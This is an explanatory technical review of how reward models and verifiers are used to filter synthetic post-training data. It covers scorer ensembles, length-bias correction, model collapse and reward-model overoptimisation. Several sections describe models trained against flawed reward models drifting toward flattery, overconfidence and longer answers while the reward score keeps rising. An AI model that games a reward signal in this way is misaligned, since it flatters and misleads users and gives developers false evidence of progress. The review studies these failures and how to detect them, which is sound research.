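The length rule probably removes many questions with short answers, and those may matter more to users than to these benchmarks. The filter also removed every prompt the judges classed as unsafe, because the lowest-scored responses to these prompts tend to be short refusals. A developer who wants to train a model to refuse unsafe requests would have to put them back.

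Yu and colleagues tested the method only with DPO. For supervised fine-tuning, a developer could apply the same rules before picking the best response to each prompt. This would take little extra computation because the scores already exist, but comparing scores across prompts brings back the problem of prompt offsets.

### Combining scorers

Averaging several scorers reduces random error, but only as far as their errors are independent. Let v be the variance of one scorer's error relative to the variance of quality, and r the correlation between different scorers' errors. The average of m equally accurate scorers then has a correlation with quality of

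$$\rho_m = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + v\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)}}$$

A single scorer with a correlation of 0.5 has v = 3, which gives:

| Scorers averaged | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Two scorers with independent errors are at least as good as any number of scorers whose errors are correlated at 0.5. Reward models trained on the same preference data will probably share biases, as did the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, so adding a different kind of check is usually better than adding another such model to an ensemble.

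*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks on questions and answers generated from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia pages. One compares each claim in an answer with the source passage. The other scores general quality without access to the passage.

With the largest generator and the strictest judge, 8.5% of examples failed only the source check, 36.6% failed only the quality check, and 17.8% failed both. The quality check therefore rejected about two thirds of the examples that the source check rejected, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the two sets of rejected examples largely disjoint. The overlap is close to the 14.3% expected if the two decisions were independent.

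The quality check was a poor test of factual accuracy. On 3,507 labelled answers from another dataset, it passed only 14% to 45% of the faithful ones, depending on the judge, while the source check passed 64% to 80%. Requiring examples to pass both checks also discards good ones that fail either check, and in the case above it left only 37% of the corpus.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each filtered set. The table shows how closely its answers matched the wording of reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

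| Filter | Data from a 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.558 | 0.573 |
| Source check | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| Quality check | 0.537 | 0.560 | 0.567 |
| Both | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.576 |

Filtering helped a little with the smallest generator and made almost no difference with the others, even though the researchers had planted errors in about a fifth of the corpus. Moving from the smallest to the largest generator raised the unfiltered score by 0.051, about three times the best gain from filtering. The score measures wording and can miss factual errors, so filtering may have helped more than the results show. Curating the data took about 18 GPU-hours, compared with 8 for fine-tuning and evaluation. A developer with a limited budget may do better to choose a stronger generator before adding filtering.

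Combining a reward model with an answer key gave mixed results in the *Policy Filtration* experiments. With ordinary PPO, the combination scored 0.2 points lower than the reward model alone on one set of Chinese school maths problems and 0.8 points higher on another.

### Correcting a known bias

When a reward model favours a measurable trait, the developer can subtract the trait's estimated effect from every score:

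$$r' = r - g \times \text{length}$$

Here g is the slope of a line fitted to scores and lengths in an audit set. This correction takes very little effort, but checking the corrected scores on the same audit set can't show whether it works, because fitting the line guarantees that they have no linear relationship with length there.

*Reward Bias Substitution* raises a more serious objection, that removing one bias can shift selection toward another. Suppose two answers are equally good. One has 120 words, including honest caveats, and scores 2.0. The other has 80 words and no caveats, and scores 1.8. Subtracting one point per 100 words changes the scores to 0.8 and 1.0, so the overconfident answer now ranks higher.

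Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern in the paper's main experiment, which used reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a length penalty, using four seeds for each setting. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither of these last two changes appeared without the penalty. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have considered the correction a success.

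Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed audit set can distinguish a correction that succeeds from one that overcorrects or replaces one bias with another, even if the true quality of every example in the set is known. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out the other two outcomes.

As a remedy, they recommend checking what the corrected reward model favours when something optimises against it, using at least two generating models and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. This is easier with one-off selection than with reinforcement learning, because the developer can select one set with the original scores and another with the corrected ones, then compare them before any training. If the corrected set has shorter responses but more unsupported claims, ranking within length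 bands won't necessarily help, since it also controls only for length.

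## Repeating generation and selection over several rounds

Developers can only select from responses that a model has already written. Many therefore fine-tune on the selected responses, generate a new pool with the resulting model, and select again. A reward model's errors then affect both which examples the developer keeps and what the next pool contains.

### Two rounds with the same reward model

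In the flattery example, the reward model overrates responses that contain a compliment, so keeping the top 10% raises their share from 20% to 55%. If the fine-tuned model produces compliments at the same rate, the second pool starts at 55%, and the same reward model overrates those responses again.

How fast the share rises from there depends on what else the new model learns. If it reproduces the selected set exactly, the top 10% of the second pool is the same as the top 1% of the first. The plain responses that survived round one all had high scores for other reasons, so they still compete fairly well. But a fine-tuned model also writes new responses. If their scores, apart from the compliment, vary as much as in the first pool, the plain ones lose that advantage:

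| Selected set | Exact copying | New variation | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 55% | 55% | 20% |
| Round 2 | 77% | 90% | 20% |
| Round 3 | 88% | 99% | 20% |

Selecting the best response to each prompt also becomes stricter with each round. If a model learns to write responses as good as the best of eight, picking the best of eight new ones is equivalent to picking the best of 64 from the original model. Four such rounds are equivalent to picking the best of 4,096.

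Repeated random selection can instead lose rare kinds of answers. A kind of answer that appears once in a thousand responses has a 37% chance of being absent from a random 1,000, and a model trained on those may stop producing it. This is one route to model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when models train repeatedly on model output. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work in which collapse also depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and how the training set grows.

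### When an imperfect verifier helps

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a single round of this process. In their theory, every example belongs to one of two classes, and the generating model gives it the wrong label with probability p. A verifier keeps correctly labelled examples with probability φ and wrongly labelled ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the kept examples becomes perfect if

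$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is higher. Rearranged, the condition is pψ < (1 − p)φ, which means that the kept set has more right labels than wrong ones. Random selection has φ = ψ, so it tolerates up to 50% wrong labels, the same as no selection. A verifier that keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones tolerates up to 75%.

The majority matters here because there are only two classes, so all wrong labels agree. For most questions, wrong answers differ from one another, so a correct minority may be enough. An experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests this. They trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, and it came within 1% of the right answer on 20.2% of them. New transformers trained on its unfiltered answers were less accurate than the original, even with 10 million examples. Keeping only the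 correct answers nearly doubled accuracy.

Other runs used verifiers that kept every correct answer and some of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the generator when 1/(1 + ψ/φ) reached about 0.65. At that point the verifier kept 54% of the wrong answers, and only about a third of the answers it kept were correct. Feng and colleagues say this turning point matches their theorem, but the theorem would put it at 0.8, because 80% of the generated answers were wrong.

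They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept 12.5%, 25% or 50% of its summaries by four rules. Two of the rules use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

| Rule for keeping summaries | Result of training on them |
|---|---|
| Most words in common with the human summary | Better than the generator in every setting |
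| Lowest perplexity under the generator itself | Better than the generator |
| Lowest perplexity under Llama-3 | Similar to random |
| Random | Worse than the generator at equal size, nearly equal with more data |

Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was no better than chance at selecting them. Training on the top 12.5% under the word-overlap rule beat training on all the human summaries, but the final test also measured word overlap, which favored this rule. Each article had only one generated summary, so these rules chose among articles rather than among summaries of the same article.

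### Where a biased verifier leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, asked what happens over many rounds. They used linear regression, where a label y equals x·θ* plus noise and the aim is to estimate the true parameters θ*. The first estimate comes from real data. In each round, the current estimate generates new labels, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the accepted ones alone determine the next estimate. The verifier accepts a label if

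$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

Here θ_c is the verifier's centre, its estimate of the true parameters θ*, and the distance between them is the verifier's bias. The radius r sets how lenient the verifier is, and σ_c allows for noise in the labels.

A case with one parameter shows the effect. Suppose x = 1, the first estimate is 1.0, and the generated labels have a standard deviation of 1. A verifier centred on 0 accepts any label within 1.5 of its centre. It rejects more high labels than low ones, so the accepted labels average only 0.51, and this becomes the next estimate. With unlimited labels in each round, the results are:

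| Round | Estimate | Error if the truth is 0 | Error if it is 0.4 | Error if it is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

An unbiased verifier keeps improving the estimate. If the verifier is mildly biased, the first round removes most of the error, but later rounds bring much of it back. If it is strongly biased, every round makes the estimate worse.

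Yi and colleagues prove both the short-term and the long-term result. The error after one round has three parts: noise from the limited number of synthetic examples, variance inherited from the first estimate, and bias from the verifier. Filtering shrinks the inherited variance, so the round helps if this reduction outweighs the other two. Over k rounds, the distance to the verifier's centre obeys

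$$E\lVert\hat\theta^k - \theta_c\rVert^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,E\lVert\hat\theta^0 - \theta_c\rVert^2 + m\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\rho^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j}$$

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, m is the number of parameters, σ² is the label noise and n_j is the number of accepted examples per direction in round j. The first term is what remains of the starting distance. With ρ = 0.7, ten rounds reduce it to less than a thousandth. The second term is sampling noise, which disappears if the samples keep growing. The estimate therefore converges to θ_c, whatever the truth is. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination. Without a verifier, larger samples limit the drift, but nothing pulls the estimate towards a better answer.

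Their experiments fit this pattern. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and, for each digit, kept the 10% of generated images that a separate model, the verifier, rated most realistic. Over 40 rounds, the best run reached an FID of 21.17 (a distance from real images, so lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The strongest verifier had itself been trained on those 60,000 images, so part of what the generator learned came indirectly from that real data. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or declined, and without a verifier it became much worse.

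Yi and colleagues also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. When they trained on the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones, the test score rose and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score stayed near its starting point.

### How well the theory fits language models

Both theories assume a single right answer, but many prompts have several good ones. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single true model to converge to. In both summarisation experiments, the best verifier also had access to the human summary of each article. A reward model scoring answers to new prompts has no such reference, and its errors are probably larger and more systematic.

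Top-K selection also differs from the verifier in the theorem, which accepts or rejects each answer and stops shifting the model's answers once they centre on what it accepts. Top-K selection always keeps the highest-scored part of the current pool. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores without limit, answers can keep getting longer every round instead of settling around a particular length.

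Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, use a less artificial setup than Yi and colleagues, drawing inputs at random instead of arranging them along fixed perpendicular directions. They find that even when the verifier measures every error exactly, stricter filtering can raise the final error if training updates only some of the parameters, as many low-compute fine-tuning methods do. This happens because too few examples survive the filter.

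In their analysis, repeated rounds shrink the initial error quickly only if the acceptance threshold is small compared with the randomness in generation. Temperature controls that randomness in a language model, so a very low temperature would leave even a good verifier with little variety to choose from.

### Repeated selection as reward maximisation

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop closer to ranking with a reward model. In each round, someone picks one of K candidates, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its score. When K is large and the model learns the picks perfectly, each round multiplies every answer's probability by e^r and rescales. After t rounds,

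$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

Liu and colleagues' acceptance rule aims for this distribution, with β = 1/t. More rounds therefore give the reward model's scores more influence, even if the developer changes no settings. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, that answer is about 148 times as likely as the other after five rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. The variance eventually falls to zero, and the model then produces only answers with the highest reward. Its answers also lose their variety if the highest-reward answers are all alike.

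Mixing in real data limits this. Ferbach and colleagues derive a bound on how far the model can move from the real data, but it applies only if the synthetic share of the training set is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates in each choice (so below 25% for four candidates). A larger share may be safe in practice. They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and selected images by how confidently a classifier could label them. Over ten rounds of purely synthetic training, the classes became increasingly unequal in size, although the score didn't explicitly favour any class. When two thirds of the training data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average score still rose before levelling off.

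### When a higher score means lower quality

Reward-model overoptimisation begins when further gains in the reward model's score lower true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised against the small ones and tracked the large one's score. For picking the best of n responses, that score followed

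$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where d measures how far selection has moved from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality rises until d = α/2β and then falls. The formula was based on data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Repeating best-of-eight selection is equivalent to taking the best of 8, 64, 512 and so on, so the formula also gives a rough picture of several rounds. If quality peaks after the second round, the first achieves 85% of the maximum gain. The gain falls to 92% of the maximum after the third round and 73% after the fourth, while the reward model's score keeps rising. A real model learns the selected responses imperfectly, so it would probably take more rounds to get as far.

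Gao and colleagues estimated that regularly replacing the reward model during reinforcement learning would recover some of the loss by correcting errors on the new kinds of response that training produces. It wouldn't recover the part of the loss caused by ordinary random error.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they collected new preferences on the latest model's responses, trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it with PPO. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds but didn't disappear, and most methods gained little after the third. The best approach was to train the reward model on the preferences from all rounds and restart the language model from its original fine-tuned version each round.

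When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, it did not recover from early overoptimisation, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. The models were small (the language model had 410 million parameters), and another reward model supplied the preferences. Reinforcement learning also changes a model much more than a round of supervised fine-tuning usually does.

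### New judgements, real data and early stopping

Updating the reward model with new judgements addresses its errors on responses unlike the ones it trained on. These judgements need to come from people or another external source, because a reward model retrained on its own choices would learn the same errors again. Any biases in the new judgements remain. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds that people's preferences may shift along with the model, in which case new labels would reflect that shift instead of correcting it.

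Adding real data counters the loss of variety and keeps the model's output close to what people write, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. A small amount of real data may not be enough. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which performance kept declining as synthetic data accumulated alongside a fixed original dataset.

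Stopping early limits how far a flawed reward model can shift the language model, though it corrects neither problem. It is especially useful if the bias is mild and the first rounds bring most of the gain. The developer should save the model from every round, because the last one may not be the best.

### Measuring whether another round helped

The developer can decide when to stop by comparing each new model with the previous one on held-out prompts, using answer keys or blind human ratings. If the reward model's score rises while these results stay level or fall, the higher reward doesn't reflect better quality. One flat result is weak evidence, because the gain from a single round may be smaller than the noise between training runs. Two flat results in a row, or a clear decline, are better grounds for stopping. The final figure should come from prompts that played no part in these decisions,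 since picking the best of several rounds favours lucky results.

Accuracy alone can miss a collapse. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reports four rounds of training in which a model learned from its own highly rewarded outputs. Two of the variants failed in opposite ways:

| Round | Accuracy, first variant | Distinct outputs per 100 | Accuracy, second variant | Distinct outputs per 100 |
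|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.4% | 82 | 35.1% | 100 |
| 3 | 33.5% | 39 | 6.7% | 99 |
| 4 | 36.5% | 5 | 11.0% | 63 |

The first variant's outputs became almost identical to one another while its accuracy hardly changed, whereas the second variant lost most of its accuracy in round three but hardly any variety. A developer would have had to measure both accuracy and variety to catch both failures.

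Counting distinct outputs is crude because two answers that differ by only a word count as distinct. *Break Step* (2026) also tracks how much the generated texts overlap in short word sequences, how well a separate fixed model predicts them, and how far their average embedding has moved. All three take little compute to measure after every round, and none depends on the reward model. They detect change but not whether the outputs have improved, so they are best used as a signal to read some of the outputs.

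The reward model should also be checked again in each round, because it may be less accurate on the new pool than it was on the first. The developer can label a small sample from each new pool to see whether the top-ranked responses are still better than random ones. If they aren't, the developer should update the reward model or stop, since another round with the same one would add little.
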